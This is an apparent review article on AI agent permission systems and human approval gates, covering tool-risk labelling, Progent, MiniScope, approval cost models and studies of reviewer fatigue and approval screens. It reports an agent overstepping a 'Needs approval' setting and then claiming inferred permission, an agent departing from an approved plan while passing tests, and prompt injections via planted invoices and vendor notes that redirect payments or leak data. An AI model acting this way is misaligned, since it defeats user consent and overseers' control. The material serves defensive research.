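Most people can say whether an assistant may spend money, send messages, delete things or read private data, but they cannot write rules about tools whose names and technical descriptions they don't understand. Software therefore has to work out which tools have these effects.

Yan tested whether a language model could do this, using tools from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. Three people labelled 120 of them by the kind of action each could take, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reached beyond the user. Yan gave the model only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

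On those 100 unseen tools, the model's full set of action labels matched the human labels exactly in 69.0 per cent of cases, and its label for the main action matched in 90.0 per cent. The difference matters for permissions because a secondary action can be the dangerous one. If a calendar tool also emails invitees, but the model labels it only as creating an event, a rule against sending messages will not block the tool.

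Yan simulated that kind of failure by applying a "never" rule to each category of action. The rule missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4 per cent of those it should have let through. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. This helped so little because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

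Yan's test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, which made it harder than ordinary use, but it was also easier in that the descriptions were not written to deceive. The model reached 72.5 per cent exact agreement on all 120 tools, compared with 43.3 per cent for keyword search, but Yan still considers it too unreliable to serve as a security boundary alone. A firm with twenty tools could have somebody check the labels by hand. Even correct labels describe the tool and not the individual call, so a rule about spending treats €5 and €50,000 alike unless another rule sets a limit.

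### Permissions written for one task

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, writes new rules for every task. A language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. As the work proceeds, the model can propose changes. A logic solver then compares the set of calls that the new rules would allow, A(P′), with the set that the current rules allow, A(P):

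- If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change adds nothing, and the software applies it automatically.
- Otherwise, the change permits at least one new call and needs approval.

In the to-do example, letting the agent post in the workplace chat expands its permissions, so the change needs approval. Restricting those posts to the user's own account narrows its permissions, so that change takes effect at once. If the model proposes permission to send mail because of the planted email, the solver classifies that as an expansion too, and the approver can refuse it.

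With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. These tests approved every expansion automatically, so they show that the model wrote good rules but do not measure how much refusing expansions protects. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the proposed changes were expansions. The two models in the *aiAuthZ* test are newer than GPT-4o and resisted AgentDojo's banking attacks without help, so the same rules would probably prevent fewer attacks today.

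Progent does not stop attacks that stay within what the task requires. Suppose the clerk says "pay this invoice" without giving an account number, and the initial rules allow a payment to any account. After the assistant reads the invoice, the model narrows the rule to the account printed there, which belongs to the fraudster. The software accepts the change because it makes the rule stricter.

MiniScope calculates which permissions to request instead of relying on a model's judgement. The agent submits a plan, and the software looks up which OAuth scopes would authorise each call. It weights each scope by the number of functions it opens, then finds the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the whole plan. The user can grant any missing permission once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it.

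Zhu and colleagues compared this calculation with asking a language model to find the smallest set. Commercial models found it in 70 to 83 per cent of cases and open models in 20 to 34 per cent. The calculation revealed six real connectors, the links between chatbots and services such as email, that requested more access than necessary. In tests using requests that a language model had invented for ten real applications, it added only 1 to 6 per cent to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18 to 60 per cent of requests still required the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user.

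Counting functions is a crude measure of danger, since a scope that allows ten read functions is rated as more dangerous than one that allows two functions, even if one of the two deletes files. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures, but these would not help with the fraudulent invoice, because their system, MiniScope, does not check a call's details within a scope. Once the assistant has permission to make transfers, MiniScope will allow a transfer to any account.

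### What remains weak

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems, including Progent and MiniScope, and tried five commercial agents. They looked for three properties: low effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. Each system had at least one, but none had all three. No developers had proved that their enforcement code was correct. This code is a small part of an agent, and Michael and Roesner think the proof would be worth the effort.

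Taking permissions back is another weak point, as only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. *CreepScope* (2026) treats leftover authority as a separate failure from a bad initial decision. For example, the firm may be right to let the assistant send payments during the monthly payment run, but wrong to leave that permission in place the next morning. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when they reopened it.

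The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent approval requests and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Michael and Roesner could examine these products only from the outside, in May and June 2026, and the settings may have changed since. They also found that a setting may not work as its label suggests. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the system had marked the call as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether.

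## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

A permission rule can hold an action until a person approves it. Each request takes the reviewer's time and delays the work, and sometimes the reviewer refuses a good action. A firm that holds every action gains little from having an agent, so firms have to decide which actions are worth the interruption.

### When asking pays

Comparing the expected results of asking and not asking gives a rule. It uses six quantities:

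- p, the chance that the action is harmful
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- V, the value of the action if it is harmless
- c, the cost of asking
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action
- f, the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmless one

If the agent acts without asking, the expected result is (1 − p) × V − p × L. If it asks, the expected result is (1 − p) × (1 − f) × V − p × (1 − d) × L − c. Asking gives the better result when

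p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the loss from making the request plus the average value lost when the reviewer refuses good actions.

Suppose that one payment in a thousand is harmful and loses the firm $10,000. A request costs $1 of the clerk's time, the clerk refuses 2 per cent of good payments, and a good payment is worth $20 to the firm. The right side is then about $1.40. If the clerk catches 90 per cent of harmful payments, asking saves $9 per payment. If the clerk catches only 15 per cent, it saves $1.50, barely more than it costs. (How often people really catch harmful actions is the subject of the next section.)

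Reversibility lowers L. If the firm has a nine in ten chance of recovering the whole payment, the expected loss falls from $10,000 to $1,000. Even the attentive clerk then saves only 90 cents per payment, which is less than the cost of asking.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, count notifying a person, having them answer and the resulting delay as separate drawbacks of asking. They model several agents that share one person, so a question from one agent can delay the others. As a result, no policy that treats each agent separately is always optimal.

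The assumed 2 per cent rate of wrongful refusals may be too low. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who refused 8 to 14 per cent of harmless requests, depending on the screen. Half the study's requests were malicious, which may have made the volunteers warier than a clerk would be. At 14 per cent, wrongful refusals in the example would cost $2.80 per payment instead of 40 cents.

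Approval requests also affect one another. If requests about trivial actions tire the clerk, and the catch rate for payments drops from 90 to 80 per cent, each payment request loses $1 of its value. A request that is worthwhile on its own can therefore make the whole system worse.

Solving the rule for p gives the risk above which asking pays:

p > (c + f × V) / (d × L + f × V)

With the attentive clerk and $100 at stake, the threshold is about 1 in 65, which someone might be able to judge from experience. With $10,000 at stake, it is about 1 in 6,400, and nobody can reliably tell whether a particular payment is just above or below that. This is a good reason to hold whole categories of expensive actions for approval instead of estimating the risk of each one.

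Some designers rule out this trade-off. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to operators of industrial plants, applies five levels of checks on matters such as evidence, authority and physical consequences. A proposal that fails any of them is ineligible, however useful it might be. In the formula, by contrast, a high V counts against asking for approval, because a wrongful refusal then loses more.

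### Criteria used in practice

Published guidance mostly sorts actions into categories. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives payments above a set amount as an example of actions that need approval. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, for an early web-browsing agent, ranked actions by potential harm and ease of reversal, and required safeguards even for small purchases, such as a pair of shoes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds handling credentials and changing permissions to these categories.

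These criteria overlap, and each works badly in some cases.

An approval rule based on reversibility has to account for what an action sets in motion and how long people have to notice. A rule based only on whether the change itself can be undone would let an agent edit a supplier's stored bank details without approval, because anyone can undo the edit in seconds. But if nobody notices the edit before the next payment run, the money goes to the new account.

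A limit on the size of each payment doesn't stop many small ones. With a $500 ceiling, twenty payments of $240 to the same new account all go through. Under the earlier assumptions, asking about one of them saves about 22 cents, much less than asking costs. But a single planted instruction may have caused all twenty, so if one is harmful, they all are. One request covering the whole $4,800 would save about $4.30. The ceiling should therefore also apply to the total paid to each payee over a period. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that the software used to sort actions take into account their frequency and recent anomalies. It also recommends fixed rules as the final authority, because planted text could cause a language model to rate an action as low-risk.

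Effects on outsiders matter even when an action involves no money. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, almost everyone felt regret after the agent sent an email without authorisation. Such effects seem to influence models' decisions much less. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but making it visible to other people had almost no effect. The scenarios were few and synthetic. Holding every outgoing message for approval would catch unauthorised emails, but it would also stop routine queries about missing order numbers and miss an edit to a shared spreadsheet that the supplier can open.

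Expanding an agent's own permissions moves no money, reaches no outsider and is easy to undo, so it needs its own criterion. L has to include the harm the agent could do with the new permissions. The hard case is an agent that is allowed to edit files, one of which stores its permission rules. Editing that file looks like any other edit, so the firm has to protect the file by name or keep it out of the agent's reach. Under Misra and colleagues' rules, an agent's authority can shrink during an incident, but model output stating a need for more authority cannot expand it.

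Letting an agent read sensitive data is riskier than it seems. In a survey of practitioners about permission requests by Salerno and colleagues, 62 per cent would never let an agent have sensitive data, while 98 per cent were more willing to grant a request if it was read-only. An assistant that opens the payroll file to check a name changes nothing, but it has now read the salaries and could include them in a later email outside the firm that the rules permit.

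### When every step is allowed

Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which an agent has to reconcile a firm's supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor. The user has told it that the auditor may receive only the totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The rules permit the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request gives no sign that the file contains data the user said not to share.

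They call this a cumulative violation, because the problem with the twenty small payments appears only when somebody adds them up. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited account, is visible in the call itself.

To find such cases, software needs a record of the agent's earlier actions. Hossain and colleagues built a system called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which records the agent's calls directly rather than relying on the agent's own account. Each new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. Before a consequential action, the software compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with the user's original restriction and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or, if the records are incomplete, unknown. In the auditor case, the records must also show whether the agent totalled the raw rows or copied them, because a proper summary and a copy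 would both have those rows in their history.

In tests with two small open models, the agents caused forbidden effects in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. When software blocked every action labelled a violation or unknown, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In a separate check, the system detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps.

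The same records can help a human reviewer. The ledger's screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact transfer and an explanation that the attachment contains material from the raw rows. Volunteers who used this screen approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, while those who saw the same facts in a chronological log approved 29 of 80. The study was too small to establish that the screen caused the difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30.

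### Tying approval to the exact action

Suppose the clerk checks report.csv, finds only totals in it and agrees to send it. If the agent rewrites the file before sending it, the file name and recipient still match the approval, but the clerk never approved the new contents. An attacker could exploit this by getting a harmless version approved and then replacing it with a harmful one.

An approval should therefore cover the tool and all its arguments, including the contents of any attachment, and lapse if any of them changes. In Cuneo and colleagues' example, a bank applies this rule to payments. For a file, the software can store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, and check that the file still matches it just before sending. Hossain and colleagues add that the details on the approval screen should come from the software's own records, because the agent's description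 of the action may be wrong.

Comparing an action with a loose description of it can also cause needless repeat requests for approval. In Pochampally's tests, whenever an agent asked a question, the reply was "Yes, go ahead with that action." Under a strict comparison, only 56 of the 122 resulting calls matched the intended action, but two reviewers judged that all 40 calls they checked carried it out. Most mismatches were differences in formatting. To avoid repeat requests, the person can approve the finished call, which the software then runs exactly as stored. One AWS option supports this by passing the prepared call to the firm's own application.

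The agent's question must also have only one meaning. The agent acted after a plain yes in 117 of 120 cases when it had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third of cases when it had asked about timing.

AWS recommends a time limit on requests, after which an unanswered request goes to another reviewer or the action stays blocked. For routine work it accepts standing approvals if each covers a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource. The clerk might approve future payments to one supplier's existing account up to $500, but not all future payments. Software should not create such approvals by itself after the clerk has said yes ten times, because repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about requests over time.

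### Approving a plan or each step

A person can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. This takes one decision instead of many and lets the person see how the steps fit together. If the plan for the audit included copying raw rows into the report, the clerk could object before any work began.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied plan approval for coding agents. Six of the ten practitioners they interviewed skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The researchers built a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts. Sixteen developers tried both this tool and the ordinary planning mode of a commercial agent. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with the new tool and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary mode.

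After the developers accepted the plans, agents carried them out without supervision. With the new tool, the agents followed 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that developers had added to the plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. The commitments differed between the two groups, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they show that an agent can depart from a plan a person has approved. One developer had asked for a shared module to avoid changing 83 places in the code separately. The agent built the module, used it in one place and changed the others individually. Every implementation passed the researchers' functional tests, which did not detect such departures.

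Developers were more willing to let an agent carry out a plan when they had reviewed it in a new tool, but they did no better on a comprehension quiz. Felder and colleagues treat acceptance as permission for a limited proposal and require the agent to ask again if the proposal's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change.

Plan approval cannot cover facts that nobody knows yet. Before anyone has seen the new account number, the clerk may approve a plan to read the invoices, match them to orders and pay them. A planted instruction can also change what the agent does after the clerk approves the plan. The payment therefore still needs its own approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* also recommends previewing the plan and confirming individual steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or out of scope.

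*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when people should check an agent's work if its mistakes can be corrected. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right, it has only a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten steps of a task right. Checking only at the end may mean searching all ten steps for the error and redoing much of the work, while checking every step wastes time when the agent is right. The model uses each step's reliability and the time needed to check work, find mistakes and redo steps to choose the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

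In a simulated test with 48 people, the model's checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with one check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The model measures time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. It does not account for how much harm a payment might do, and a check after the payment would be too late to prevent that harm.

### Leaving the agent to decide when to ask

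Developers can also train the agent to recognise when it should stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 91 per cent of the relevant actions, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked before almost all payments, high-stakes messages and changes to document permissions.

Models do worse when they must judge for themselves whether to ask. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action in the same scenario. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5 per cent of the time when judging and 4.2 per cent when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Three of the models scored between 97 and 100 per cent on another test, in which a written policy determined the right decision. A firm should therefore write down which actions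 need approval, even if it trusts the agent's judgement, and enforce the important rules outside the agent.

A last-minute reminder helps only a little. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen by asking them, just before the final step, whether to submit the action or stop. This reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points overall. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the decisive fact was on the current page, but almost zero when the agent had read it several steps earlier in an email. An agent can thus miss a problem that builds up over several steps for much the same reason as a person who sees only the final request.

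A separate model can make the decision instead. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to sort each action into execute, ask or refuse. They argue that existing safeguards flag such broad classes of action that writing to a scratch file can trigger the same response as deleting every user's files. Raising their model's adjustable threshold makes it ask more often before acting, which means more unnecessary questions but fewer missed ones. The threshold never overrides a refusal. The strongest commercial models they tested, without special training, made the right choice in only about 70 to 73 per cent of cases. Two language models supplied most of the reference answers, although the researchers settled disagreements and checked the test set.

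Sometimes the agent needs a fact more than permission, and it may be able to find that fact itself. In Wang and colleagues' model, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the firm's files explain the supplier's new account number, and each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding the explanation if it is there. The first search then has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 per cent chance. The assistant should soon stop searching and ask the clerk. If it has other invoices to match, it may do better to ask earlier and work on those while it waits.

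## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

How well an approval gate works depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses. In the earlier example with $10,000 at stake, each request cost the firm about $1.40, and asking for approval barely paid for itself if the clerk caught only 15 per cent of harmful payments. Experiments in 2026 found catch rates from under 10 per cent to about 75 per cent. The rate seems to depend on how rare the harm is, what the reviewer can see and how much work it takes to check.

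### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

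Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At 13.6 per cent, an approval request in the payment example prevents an average loss of $1.36 but costs $1.40, so the firm would do slightly better not to ask. After 50 or more prompts, a request prevents an average loss of about 50 cents.

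The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, because deleting a database in the test environment would have harmed no one. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth one sooner. Some of the decline may therefore reflect which testers got that far, and the rest fatigue. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, would replace most prompts.

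In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they approve out of habit, but the figure alone is weak evidence. If 999 in every thousand commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. The experiment is more informative because it included a command that everyone should have refused.

### Why attention fails

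Psychologists studied this problem in people who supervise automated machinery long before anyone had to approve an AI agent's commands. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Complacency is a related failure, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. Raja Parasuraman, a co-author of the four-function model of automation described earlier, reviewed both with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not cure it. A programmer who has to answer a prompt every minute while trying to finish a feature has the same competing demands on their attention.

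People watching for rare signals also tend to miss more of them over time, even if they have nothing else to do. Approval fatigue combines this decline in vigilance with the effort of answering each request.

All of this gets worse when harmful requests are rare, because experience then teaches people to approve without checking. Suppose the clerk reviews 50 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. The clerk will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days. On the other 19 days, approving immediately gives the same result as reading carefully, and it is faster. If the clerk approves a harmful request, they may not find out for weeks, until the supplier complains about a missing payment.

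Records of real code reviews are consistent with this account. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

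Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. The agents were updated during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out better code as the explanation.

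Repeated warnings can still work. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). People continued past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but past 70 per cent of its warnings about faulty security certificates. A warning's design, and what people have learned to expect from it, can therefore make a large difference. Browser warnings also have an advantage over most permission prompts, because they appear only when the software has found something suspicious. If an agent asks about every command, the user can't tell from the requests which commands are suspicious.

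### Rules that hand the decision back

People might do better if they made their decisions before the requests arrived. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

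One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

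The step-by-step group blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, the group with the model's help blocked 53.9 per cent, and the rule writers blocked about 40 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the step-by-step group (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the group with the model's help, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

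The rules did little because most of them still left the decision to the participant. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". The "ask" rules triggered prompts for 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of those, or two thirds. The step-by-step group approved only 40 per cent of its overreach prompts. Just 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

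Part of the gap in approval rates arises because people who had set private information to "never" received no prompts about it, so those prompts went to people who objected less. This cannot explain the 20-point difference in blocking, because that figure includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. The rule writers may have approved so much because they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the serious cases, but Yan's experiment did not test that.

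Participants seem to have chosen "ask" when a category included both actions they wanted and actions they didn't. The deletion category, for example, covered a duplicate itinerary that the assistant was supposed to remove and an old work timesheet that it was not. An "allow" rule would have let the assistant delete the timesheet, and a "never" rule would have stopped it from removing the itinerary. Before writing their rules, participants had judged two examples from each category. In 66 cases they gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of these cases became "ask" rules.

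Mixed categories only partly explain why people chose "ask". Every private-information action that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and "ask" looks like a cautious choice when it is unclear what the assistant will try to do. In practice it gave limited protection, as participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

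Overreach is not always harmful, though. In the step-by-step group, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, probably because they did not mind it. The experiment therefore measures how well approval keeps an agent to its task, which is broader than whether people notice danger. The money was imaginary, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the original random sample, which had only 16 rule writers, gave a similar difference of 25.0 points. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling did not indicate how much overreach they blocked.

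### What the approval screen contains

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the screen leaves out the decisive fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80, users had set approvals to happen automatically. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Public reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely report prompts that work.

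Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens that differed in how much the reviewer could see. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960 across all volunteers.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
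| The exact details of the tool call as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log in time order as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from added information, which reduced unsafe approvals from 66 to 39. The last screen only reorganised the facts in the log, and volunteers who used it approved ten fewer forbidden requests than those who used the log.

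That last gain is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. Each person judged six forbidden requests, so two or three careless volunteers in the log group could account for most of the difference. After adjusting for variation between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Organising the evidence probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

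The catch rates in the table are probably higher than a firm would see in practice, because on average half the requests the volunteers saw were forbidden. Even the plainest screen had a catch rate of 45 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, where one dangerous command appeared among many ordinary ones. The studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the rarity of dangerous commands.

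The organised screen also depends on software that can find the relevant history. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor without human reviewers at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It gave a correct alert at 107 of them, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence at six. At 120 matching harmless points, it gave five false alerts and two reports of insufficient evidence. It did best on violations visible in a single call, catching 38 of 40.

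The monitor needed the user's own restriction to do this well. When it looked for generally sensitive actions instead, it caught 30 of the 80 multi-step violations, down from 69, and gave 15 false alerts. It caught 60 of the 80 when attackers used a strategy designed to evade it, and 51 when some of its records were missing. Reviewers may also accept a confident summary from the monitor that is wrong, which could create a new kind of automation bias. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this with deliberately false summaries.

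### Watching an agent use a computer

People who supervise an agent as it works through websites see more than a single request, but this may not help them find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, a participant trusted a log that listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

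The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent's answer than those who missed one with the old display. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each study had 12 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the results suggest that an approval screen should not be judged by how quickly or confidently people use it.

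Supervising an agent can also narrow people's attention. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked people to oversee an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or hidden fees. Human supervision helped avoid more of these designs. But participants said they had missed the manipulation in 66 per cent of cases when supervising, compared with 59 per cent when browsing alone. Several had looked only at the product or tab that the agent selected. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, which took their attention away from the website.

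People are even worse at detecting harmful actions when an attacker has compromised the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, to do with compromised agents. People noticed a problem at a rate of 8.6 per cent with only a static notice about possible risks, 20 per cent with a reminder that stayed on the screen and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work. They correctly identified the attack less often, at a rate of 2.7 per cent with the static notice and 17.2 per cent with the interrupting alert.

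The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised detection from 6.3 to 40 per cent in a cover letter task and from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a search task. Detection rose only to 15 per cent with travel plans and email, where people had more details to verify. People who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the warnings as evidence of a well-protected system.

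Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions had explained that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, but participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

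Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than others. The defects were programming errors rather than dangerous actions, but reviewers face a similar difficulty when a harmful action looks like a successful one.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan appears before the work begins, when the user has no half-finished task to return to, and it describes choices the user cares about. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversee agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who pays little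 attention to permission prompts may still be careful at one of these points.

The difference is weaker evidence about safety than it appears. A user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong design or leaves out a feature, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it. Anthropic does not report how many rejected plans were dangerous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, adds that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later call.

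In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. While 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approve them by default. The response of Anthropic's testers to a clearly dangerous command suggests that these self-reports may overstate how carefully people check, although the testers were different people in an artificial setting.

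### Changes that help

The best-supported change is to show more in the approval request. People refuse more forbidden requests when the screen shows the exact action, the user's original restriction and the relevant history, although they take about twice as long and also refuse a few more harmless requests. In the payment example, asking for approval gains the firm roughly $1.80 per payment after costs, using the error rates for the plainest screen. The most detailed screen raises this to roughly $2.75, even if the clerk's time costs twice as much. These gains would shrink if people caught a smaller share of harmful requests when such requests became rare.

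The evidence on timing is more mixed. Interrupting people works better than showing them a notice they can ignore, provided they can easily check the problem. A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task containing them came right after one where the agent's code had visibly failed. They fixed one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had that task in between, and across all task orders, having already seen a visible failure made no difference. Zhou and colleagues found that mid-task checkpoints saved time, but their experiment did not show whether people caught more harmful actions.

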